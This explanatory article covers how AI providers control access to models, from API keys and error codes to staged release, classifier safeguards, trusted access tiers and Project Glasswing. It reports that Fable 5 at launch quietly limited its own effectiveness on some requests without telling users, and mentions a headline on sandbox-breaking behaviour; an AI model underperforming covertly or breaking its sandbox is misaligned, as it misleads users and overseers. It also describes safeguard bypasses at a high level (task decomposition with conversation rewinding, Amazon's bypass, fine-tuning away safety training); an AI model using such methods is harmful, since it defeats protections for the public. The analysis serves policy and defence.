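# Controlling Which AI Models a Person or Agent May Call

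## How access to an AI model is granted and refused

Access control for AI models means deciding who may send requests to which model and enforcing that decision in software. Few users of the strongest models have their own copy. The model runs on the computers of a provider, the company that answers requests to it either directly or through a cloud platform such as Amazon's. Because every request goes through the provider's computers, the provider can refuse some of them. Developers have used this control to run waiting lists and block whole countries, and some now run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a stronger or less restricted model than the public gets.

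### The path of a request

Suppose a company wants a program that summarises its contracts. Someone at the company opens an account with the provider and creates a key, a long secret string that the program attaches to every request. The program sends its requests to the provider's API (application programming interface), the channel through which one piece of software uses another. The sample request in *Claude API errors*, a manual page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, contains a model identifier ("claude-sonnet-5"), a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) on the answer, and the user's message. The program uses the identifier to choose the model, and a rule about a named model attaches to that identifier.

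OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, accepts either a key or a short-lived token. Both are bearer credentials, so anyone who presents one gets the account's access. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, a cancelled key stops working within a few seconds, while most other changes to a key take up to 15 minutes to spread and some take longer.

A request can fail at several points along the way, and the failures look different to the program that sent it. On the Claude API the main ones are these:

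| Point of failure | Cause | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Key | The key is malformed or no longer valid | Error 401 |
| Permission | The key is valid but lacks permission for the resource | Error 403 |
| Account settings | The model requires data retention and the customer has it switched off | Error 400 |
| Volume | The customer has hit a rate limit or spending cap | Usually error 429 |
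| Safeguards | A filter flags the content | Code 200 (success), with a marker for refusal |

A program that checks only for error codes will miss refusals made by a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. The filter behind these refusals is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five grounds for refusal: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and a general category for the rest. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of the five. It charges for some refusals, in categories where it measures few false alarms, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards.

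A refused request may still get an answer from a different model, so the model identifier in a request doesn't always show which model answered. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. On the API, the customer has to set up this fallback, and the response then names the model that answered. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in an earlier version of the fallback, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so independent evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they were scoring.

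The last step is logging. Every response carries an ID that the customer can quote if something goes wrong, and providers differ in how much else they keep. OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse. Anthropic keeps no conversation content from its API by default, but its *API and data retention* page requires 30 days of storage for anyone using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic may also keep flagged conversations with any model for up to two years.

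Providers want these records because some misuse shows only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) cites people who repeatedly probe the safeguards or coordinate across accounts. But the record-keeping rule prevents a hospital or law firm that has promised to store nothing with outsiders from calling Fable 5 unless it changes its settings or gets Anthropic's express permission. OpenAI avoids this problem by automatically monitoring content that stays in the customer's own storage, or under encryption keys that only the customer holds, so that OpenAI's staff cannot read it.

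### Who is asking, and what they may do

Controlling access involves checking who is making a request (authentication) and deciding what they may do (authorisation). The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication as proof that someone possesses and controls an authenticator, such as a password, associated with a particular account. To authorise is to decide whether to grant access, typically by automatically evaluating the subject's attributes. Another NIST definition of authorisation covers programs and processes as well as human users. A principal is any person, program or agent whose permission the system checks.

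Neither step establishes who the account holder is in real life. A thief with a working key, for example, passes authentication. NIST uses the term "identity proofing" for collecting and verifying information about a person until there is some assurance that the claimed identity is real. A provider that wants to keep a model away from particular people has to do some identity proofing first, or it may check permissions for the wrong identity.

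Error codes only roughly follow the distinction between authentication and authorization. Anthropic returns 401 for an invalid key and 403 for a valid key that lacks permission. In OpenAI's *Error codes*, 401 also covers a caller with a valid key whose network address is not on the customer's allowlist, and 403 covers a caller in an unsupported country. The country check is based on where a request comes from, which is weak evidence of who sent it.

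### Four places where a rule can sit

The developer, the cloud platform, the customer's own organisation and the state can each restrict a model. Anthropic's data retention rule involves the first three. Anthropic, as the developer, applies the rule wherever the Fable and Mythos models are offered. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business AWS rents out models, Fable 5 is marked "unavailable" for customers whose accounts do not permit retention, as AWS's *Data retention* shows. If such a customer sends a request anyway, AWS blocks it and returns an error. An administrator in the customer's organisation can switch retention on for a single workspace, so that one team can call the model while the rest of the company continues to store nothing.

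Employers can also set their own rules. OpenAI attaches model permissions to each project in a customer's account, along with limits on how many requests per minute the project may send to each model. A government can bind all of these parties by statute or order, and the United States issued such an order in June 2026.

A request goes through only if all of these rules allow it, so an employer cannot give its staff a model that the developer has withheld from the company. A user who is refused can therefore find it hard to tell who refused them and whom to ask.

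### From staged release to structured access

All these checks depend on the user not having the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model with no account and no log. In 2022 Stability AI launched its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the launch (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023).

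In 2019, OpenAI had to decide how to release GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published the weights of the model's four sizes one at a time: 124 million parameters (individual weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that this staged release gave OpenAI time to study the risks of each size before publishing the next, and gave the public time to grow warier of what it read. Meanwhile, four research partners, including Cornell University, studied the models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

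It is hard to show that the delay prevented anything. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse who had little technical skill and no apparent plans to act. The groups most likely to have the resources and motive, such as state-sponsored ones, were the hardest to observe. During the same nine months, a student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it, and a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. OpenAI's team conceded that motivated actors could replicate the largest model whether or not the company released it. On this evidence, staged release mostly held back people who posed little threat, though nobody could have known that in February.

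In June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the weights. It gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and the company could respond to misuse after release, which it could not do with published weights. It admitted approved customers for approved uses and reviewed each application before it went live, asking among other things how open-ended the application was and who its end users would be. The programme for academic researchers alone drew tens of thousands of applicants for what OpenAI called a very limited number of places at the start. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021 and credited better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more closely (OpenAI, 2021). OpenAI also limited access to GPT-4 at first. Millions of developers asked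 for access before the company opened it to all paying API customers in 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*.

*Structured access*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane (2022), supplied the theory for what OpenAI was doing. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls.

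Shevlane argued against relying on partial disclosure because "how to" information leaves users knowing either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. For instance, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could find substitute code online, and those who did had full use of the model. A developer also cannot take information back or stop its recipients from passing it on. For these reasons, Shevlane counted GPT-3 as structured access and GPT-2 as selective disclosure, and considered the GPT-2 release crude because its smaller models were worse at both good and bad uses.

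One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in developers, who have a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replied that open release lets each user do as they like with the model but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. People would gain that say only through wider governance, such as government standards for access, similar to laws against selling alcohol to minors. The point about freedom is a good one, but the remedy moves power from companies to states, and whether that is an improvement depends on the state.

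OpenAI continued to restrict access by country after it dropped the GPT-3 waiting list. Developers in Cuba, Iran and Russia, among other places, still could not sign up, as AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) noted. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries, does not allow access from anywhere else, and may suspend an account that offers it there. In September 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that firms from restricted regions, including China, had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic said it worried that governments could compel such companies to share data or assist intelligence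 services, and that the companies could use Claude's outputs to train rival models.

### The safety claim

Restricting a named model reduces harm if two testable conditions hold: dangerous users lose something they cannot get elsewhere, and useful users do not lose more.

A restriction on access becomes less effective as the same capability becomes available elsewhere. Its lead time is the period between imposing it and the day others can get that capability elsewhere, which for GPT-2 was months at most. A restriction may even shorten its own lead time. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the absence of OpenAI's products from China spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. The article doesn't measure this effect, and Chinese companies had other reasons to build models, but if the effect is real,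 it counts against such blocks.

Losses to legitimate users are easier to overlook, because a researcher who never gets an account leaves no refused requests in anyone's log. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's biology classifiers would hinder legitimate users, and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. If the possible harm is large enough, even a small reduction in its probability can justify many needless refusals. But this reasoning could justify refusing almost any request from almost anyone unless it is applied only where the model adds to what a malicious user could do without it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrowing access as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow, and argues against restricting low-risk systems because of worries about the most powerful ones.

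## Choosing what to restrict: a model, its safeguards or a capability

An access rule can restrict a whole model, so that only approved users can call it. It can instead vary the safeguards, so that everyone calls the same model but vetted users get fewer refusals. Or it can restrict one category of knowledge, such as methods for growing dangerous viruses, and leave the rest of the model open. In 2026 Anthropic withheld one model from the public and, less than three months later, released a similar one with extra safeguards, so its figures allow some comparison between withholding a model and adding safeguards.

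### Withholding the whole model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations that defend or maintain critical software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. The model was far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are code that uses those flaws to attack. Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were strong enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the company wanted to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers got similar models.

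Outsiders can't get around this kind of restriction with clever prompting, because they can't send the model a prompt. The provider checks only the account and the model identifier, so it doesn't have to judge individual requests. But the public can't use the model for anything, including work unrelated to hacking. When Anthropic released the successor to everyone in June, with safeguards on dangerous subjects, more than 95% of sessions in its early data never triggered them. A ban on the whole model would have blocked those sessions too.

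### One model under two names

In June, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both have the same weights, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing the model, describes them as "two configurations". Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and for the development of frontier language models. At launch, requests that the classifiers flagged as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

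The cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic tested the safeguards on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model builds attacks on the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8.

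Anthropic can lift the safeguards for one subject and keep the others. The Glasswing partners got the model without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version that kept the cyber safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones. Anthropic called both versions Mythos 5 in its launch post.

OpenAI had taken a different route in April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it offers only to vetted defenders. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a fine-tuned variant of GPT-5.4, meaning one trained further on a narrower set of examples. The variant refuses less security work and has some new skills, such as analysing a compiled program without its source code. Because the permissiveness is in the weights, OpenAI has to train, test and run a second model instead of switching off a filter on the first.

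The successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was mainly more permissive, and OpenAI didn't expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differ. When a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a web development tool, the default GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. The same model wrote the exploit for a verified defender, whose requests face looser classifiers. It would not run the exploit against a live target, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do so.

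A developer can also try to weaken a model's skill in a particular area. ITPro quotes Anthropic on experiments to "differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Opus 4.7. An attacker can't get a model to use a skill it lacks, but a vetted defender can't either, so the developer still needs another model for defenders.

### Restricting categories of knowledge

A vaccine researcher and a terrorist might both ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A filter that checks only the text has to treat them alike. Refusing deprives the researcher of a useful answer, but answering lets the terrorist split a forbidden project into many such questions and combine the answers, a method called a decomposition attack. Users can also invent a respectable reason for asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes using verified facts about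 the user to settle these cases.

Under this scheme, experts would divide sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what verification each requires. In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all, CRISPR gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer as the model produced it. Users without the required credential would get a refusal that names the one they need. If the classifier was unsure, the system could log more and review the answer before releasing it.

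Recognising whether a request falls into the restricted category is the difficult part. A provider could train separate models with different knowledge. This is robust because the forbidden knowledge is absent, but the provider might have to maintain dozens of models. The quickest option to build is a classifier outside the model, as Anthropic uses with Fable, connected to a record of the user's credentials. However, providers often make the classifier weaker than the model to keep responses fast, and attackers can exploit the difference.

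Wybitul's most original idea is to build access control into the model. The developer first trains the model to lose its knowledge in every restricted category, then distils it into a new model that has a small expert module for each category. During distillation, a technique called gradient routing makes examples about virology change only the virology module. The finished model has to activate that module to answer a question about viral proteins. An external mechanism detects the activation and stops the model if the user isn't authorised. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid detection would lose access to the knowledge stored in it.

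This is an attractive property, but the proposal was entirely theoretical when Wybitul published it in May 2025. It also depends on cleanly separating the virology knowledge from the rest of the model's weights. If the model can work out enough virology from the general biology that remains, the gate protects less than it appears to. Some harmful projects may also consist entirely of steps that legitimate work needs, in which case no set of categories will separate the two.

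The case for verification is strongest for requests that a provider already refuses. A legitimate user can accept the refusal, as now, or verify and get an answer, so nobody is worse off as long as the checks keep out most malicious users. Requiring verification for requests that the model currently answers would burden legitimate users. To estimate how much, Wybitul searched the topics of a million conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans and found that 0.85% concerned pathogens, so even a crude system that demanded verification for all of them would affect few conversations. However, almost all of the burden would fall on people who work in biology and medicine, and the sample left out companies that use the API. Wybitul also acknowledges that some countries don't issue the certificates and that linking real names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

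### Sorting whole systems into tiers

Chai K. Toh and Vasu Raj Jain returned to the whole system as the unit of control in September 2026. Their proposal, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, has three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Education and AI literacy | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2. AI for Exploration | Research and development | Registered users, with tighter checks as capability rises | Open or gated |
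| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full logging | Not publicly downloadable |

An evaluator would rate a system separately on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the domain it works in, and its declared use and safety record. Each rating points to a tier, and the highest one decides:

T = max(T<sub>capability</sub>, T<sub>autonomy</sub>, T<sub>domain</sub>, T<sub>use and safety</sub>)

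The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only responds to prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or modify its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2. Because the highest rating determines the tier, a developer can't move a powerful system into Tier 1 by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want an independent body to define the tiers, because no outsider checks the ratings developers give their own systems, and legislation is slow and coarse.

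On a plain reading, these rules would put Fable 5 in Tier 3 and close it to the general public, even if its safeguards make it no more useful to a hacker than Opus 4.8. Evidence of safety can widen access within a tier, but it can't move a frontier system to a lower one. None of the four ratings directly measures whether people can already get the same capability elsewhere. MAIAM is easier to administer than Wybitul's categories but much less precise.

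### Why a name is a poor measure of capability

A regulator or an employer can't learn much from a model identifier about what a user can do. Fable 5's safeguards changed several times while its name stayed the same. Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that, at launch, Fable limited its own effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models and didn't tell the user. Anthropic replaced this safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model within two days of the launch. It tightened the cyber classifier before the model returned to service in July, and an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

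Users can also get more from a model by changing how they run it. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, lists five levels of reasoning effort for Fable and Mythos, along with tools and subagents that work in parallel. OpenAI has seen people get stronger cyber capabilities from existing models by using more computing power and better harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tasks and tools. It concludes that risk "isn't defined by the model alone".

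These effects are hard to predict. On ExploitBench, a harness that told Mythos 5 to keep trying whenever it gave up early raised its average score only from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16. But Anthropic reports that a file for notes improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Scores can also change when a test is repeated. In a test of how much a model could speed up the training of a language model, the published speedups were about 30 times for Opus 4.6 and 35 times for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic ran the test again, Opus 4.6 stayed near 31 and Opus 4.7 rose to 51. A rule based on the published scores would have treated the two models as nearly equal.

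Fine-tuning can remove safeguards as well as add skills. MAIAM cites work by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, who spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Zhan and colleagues did something similar to GPT-4 through its fine-tuning API, without access to its weights.

Finally, a user can combine models. Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals. It broke short hacking tasks into pieces, gave the pieces to a target model and rewound the conversation whenever the target's safeguards blocked it. The attacker completed 57% of the tasks through Opus 4.8 and 5% through Fable 5. The 5% figure is encouraging, but the test shows why an evaluator who examines each model alone may underestimate what a user can do with two.

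### Anthropic's retest of the Amazon bypass

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government placed export controls on both new models, and Anthropic suspended them for all users. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

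Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration: Claude Haiku 4.5 (from Anthropic's line of small, cheap models), Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

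If the retest is right, an attacker could have got everything the bypass provided from a cheap model, and suspending Fable 5 left all the reported capabilities available elsewhere. In that case, bypassing a safeguard is weak evidence of danger until someone has compared the result with what other models produce.

Anthropic, however, had an interest in finding the bypass harmless, because that helped its case for bringing back its two newest models, which were out of service. Its post doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts or the hints that each weaker model received, and a flaw is much easier to find once somebody knows where to look. The retest also covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, so it can't rule out that the same method would have worked on harder tasks. Anthropic argues that the method was narrow and reached only routine defensive work, which Fable blocks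 as a precaution. It also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, programmers get more false alarms so that Fable won't do something Haiku 4.5 can do. That may have been acceptable to get the model back into service, but the classifier seems to add little safety.

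### Testing for added capability

Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards) on four criteria. One is capability gain, which means how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models. The others are the number of tasks it works for, the effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Capability gain also works as a test of whether to restrict a model in the first place. For a particular harmful task and type of user:

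added capability = success with the model − success with the best available alternative

A tester comparing a model with an alternative has to allow the same time, money and tools for both, or the comparison will measure the harness instead of the model. The alternative can be anything the user could realistically get, such as another company's model, ordinary hacking software or a hired expert. Restricting the model makes sense if it gives the user much more capability than the alternative, the possible harm is serious and the rule would stop the people it is meant to stop. If the model adds almost nothing, restricting it burdens legitimate users and protects almost nobody, even if the model scores highly on its own.

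Take the cyber skills of Mythos 5 in June 2026. Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale, can stand for the alternative. Anthropic tested both without safeguards:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a full working exploit for Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 |
| Complete the steps of an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 38 |
| Find a flaw that crashes open-source software, without clues | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 |
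| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 |

These figures strongly support keeping exploit writing away from the general public. They only weakly support restricting the reproduction of known flaws, since a user who lost Mythos 5 could do nearly as well with Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's score of 34% on the Chrome task does little to change these conclusions. Amazon's bypass mostly produced a list of vulnerabilities, so the small differences at the bottom of the table are consistent with Anthropic's retest.

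Opus 4.8 has cyber safeguards, so a real attacker would probably have got less out of it than the table suggests. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an exploit can do, so 88.4% is not a success rate against real browsers. The UK AI Security Institute provided some outside support for the gap when it tested early versions of Mythos 5 on expert-level cyber tasks and found them ahead of GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model in the comparison.

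Tests on known flaws may also miss part of what a model adds. In November, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for the newer Opus 5.5 without safeguards. But *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) also relays Anthropic's account of an unnamed security firm, which found that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. A flaw that nobody else knows about can be more useful to an attacker than many published ones. This supports some restriction on searching for new flaws, though a lighter one than on writing exploits. The provider also has to repeat the comparison as alternatives improve.

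### Trading safeguards against access

A provider can admit more people if it trusts its safeguards, and it can block fewer requests if it knows its users. Anthropic takes the first approach with Fable and the second with Mythos. Its filters and its knowledge of users are both imperfect, so it has to decide who will be harmed by the errors.

Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 early, even though this meant blocking harmless requests. It set the classifiers to block some material that it knew was probably benign, so that an attacker who got past them would most likely still reach only harmless material. Anthropic calls this band of probably benign material the safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, it blocked almost everything at launch. According to Anthropic, a narrower filter would have taken more research and delayed the release by weeks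 or months.

The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected biologists much more. Even after the August update, Fable was not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. The update mainly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. According to Anthropic's help page, users can turn off the automatic switch to another model, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation so that they can reword it. Blocks fell again in November. In early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks had not improved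 safety.

Even the wide margin only slows a skilled attacker. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. A public contest on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards produced only two jailbreaks in roughly 100,000 attempts, both on simpler tasks. However, contestants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a blocked conversation. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

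Safeguards and access rules also fail in different ways. If someone publishes a jailbreak, anyone with an ordinary account can try it until the provider fixes the problem. A stolen Mythos account helps only the people who hold it, but it gives them the model's stronger capabilities without a jailbreak. It therefore makes sense to use both. OpenAI still blocks vetted defenders from using its models for credential theft and malware deployment, and it requires individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security.

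Anthropic also shares some of Mythos's capability without giving people direct access to the model. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plans have been able to run Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and returns a list of vulnerabilities with suggested patches. They never prompt Mythos directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access. The list could still help an attacker if the code also runs on other people's computers, as most open-source code does. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, so the protection depends partly on whether Anthropic can tell who owns the code.

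## Setting access tiers and choosing who qualifies

A provider that withholds a capability from the public must decide who gets it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic now run trusted access programmes with published tiers and application forms. In April 2026, Anthropic chose the users of its strongest model itself, and nearly all were large organisations. Since October, freelance bug hunters with a passport and a paid account have been able to apply.

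### The case for a head start

*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed a strategy called differential access. The strategy shapes who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. The right amount of control depends on the risk. For lower-risk capabilities, IAPS favours open access and active promotion among important defenders. For medium-risk ones, it favours controlled distribution that gives some defenders priority.

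The argument for giving defenders a head start is that defence takes longer than attack. A model that finds a flaw in a web server helps both sides, but the defender has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing and persuade users to install it, while an attacker only has to exploit the flaw. If both get the model on the same day, many attacks will happen before the flaws are patched.

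Ee and Kraprayoon, who co-wrote that paper, returned to the argument in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) after Anthropic tried something similar. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which slows the spread of a disease without curing it. They point out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best models by about eight months. At that rate, a model similar to Anthropic's April model would be available to download around December. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also concludes that controlled access may slow the spread of offensive capabilities but is unlikely to last. The value of restricting access therefore depends on how many flaws defenders fix before similar models become public.

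Some critics think tiers are a distraction. The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that defenders still have to find and patch flaws before hackers use them, and that there are better strategies than tiering access. Defenders do have to do that work, but early access gives them more time to do it, so the two approaches are compatible.

### Project Glasswing and selection by invitation

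Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the scheme began with 11 outside partners (including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

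In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

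Choosing organisations by how much their work affects others makes sense when places are scarce, because a repair to the Linux kernel, for example, protects everyone who installs the update. But Anthropic estimated those effects, and organisations outside the scheme had no published criteria to meet. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access.

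### What the head start has produced

The clearest gains came where the people using the model also controlled the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the weaker Claude Opus 4.6. The first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, says the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.

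Fixes have come more slowly in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, of which 75 had been patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

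In May, most of these reports were still within the 90 days that Anthropic normally allows before it publishes a flaw. By September, that was a weaker excuse for leaving findings unpublished. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic had by then counted 26,153 findings, but the ledger contained 2,736. It marked 202 as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard said 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

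The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic reported to other people, so it leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products. The total benefit is larger than either figure, but outsiders can't check how much larger. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers would use them, but that doesn't explain why its two counts of fixed flaws disagree.

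A stronger model doesn't remove the shortage of people to check and repair code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security scanner, business customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these were, so the figure can't be compared with the 75 open-source patches. Still, it suggests that owning the code and having staff to fix it can matter more than having the best model.

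OpenAI's evidence is weaker. In April it credited its scanner, Codex Security, with contributing to more than 3,000 fixes for high-severity or critical flaws. Codex Security is a separate product from OpenAI's trusted access programme, so the figure doesn't measure what vetting users achieved.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for cyber work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone who wants to patch the code or someone who wants to attack it. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals. Teams that wanted a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source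 software and critical infrastructure.

In April OpenAI announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI wanted "clear, objective criteria" and more automated decisions, and did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it still limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to a small group at first.

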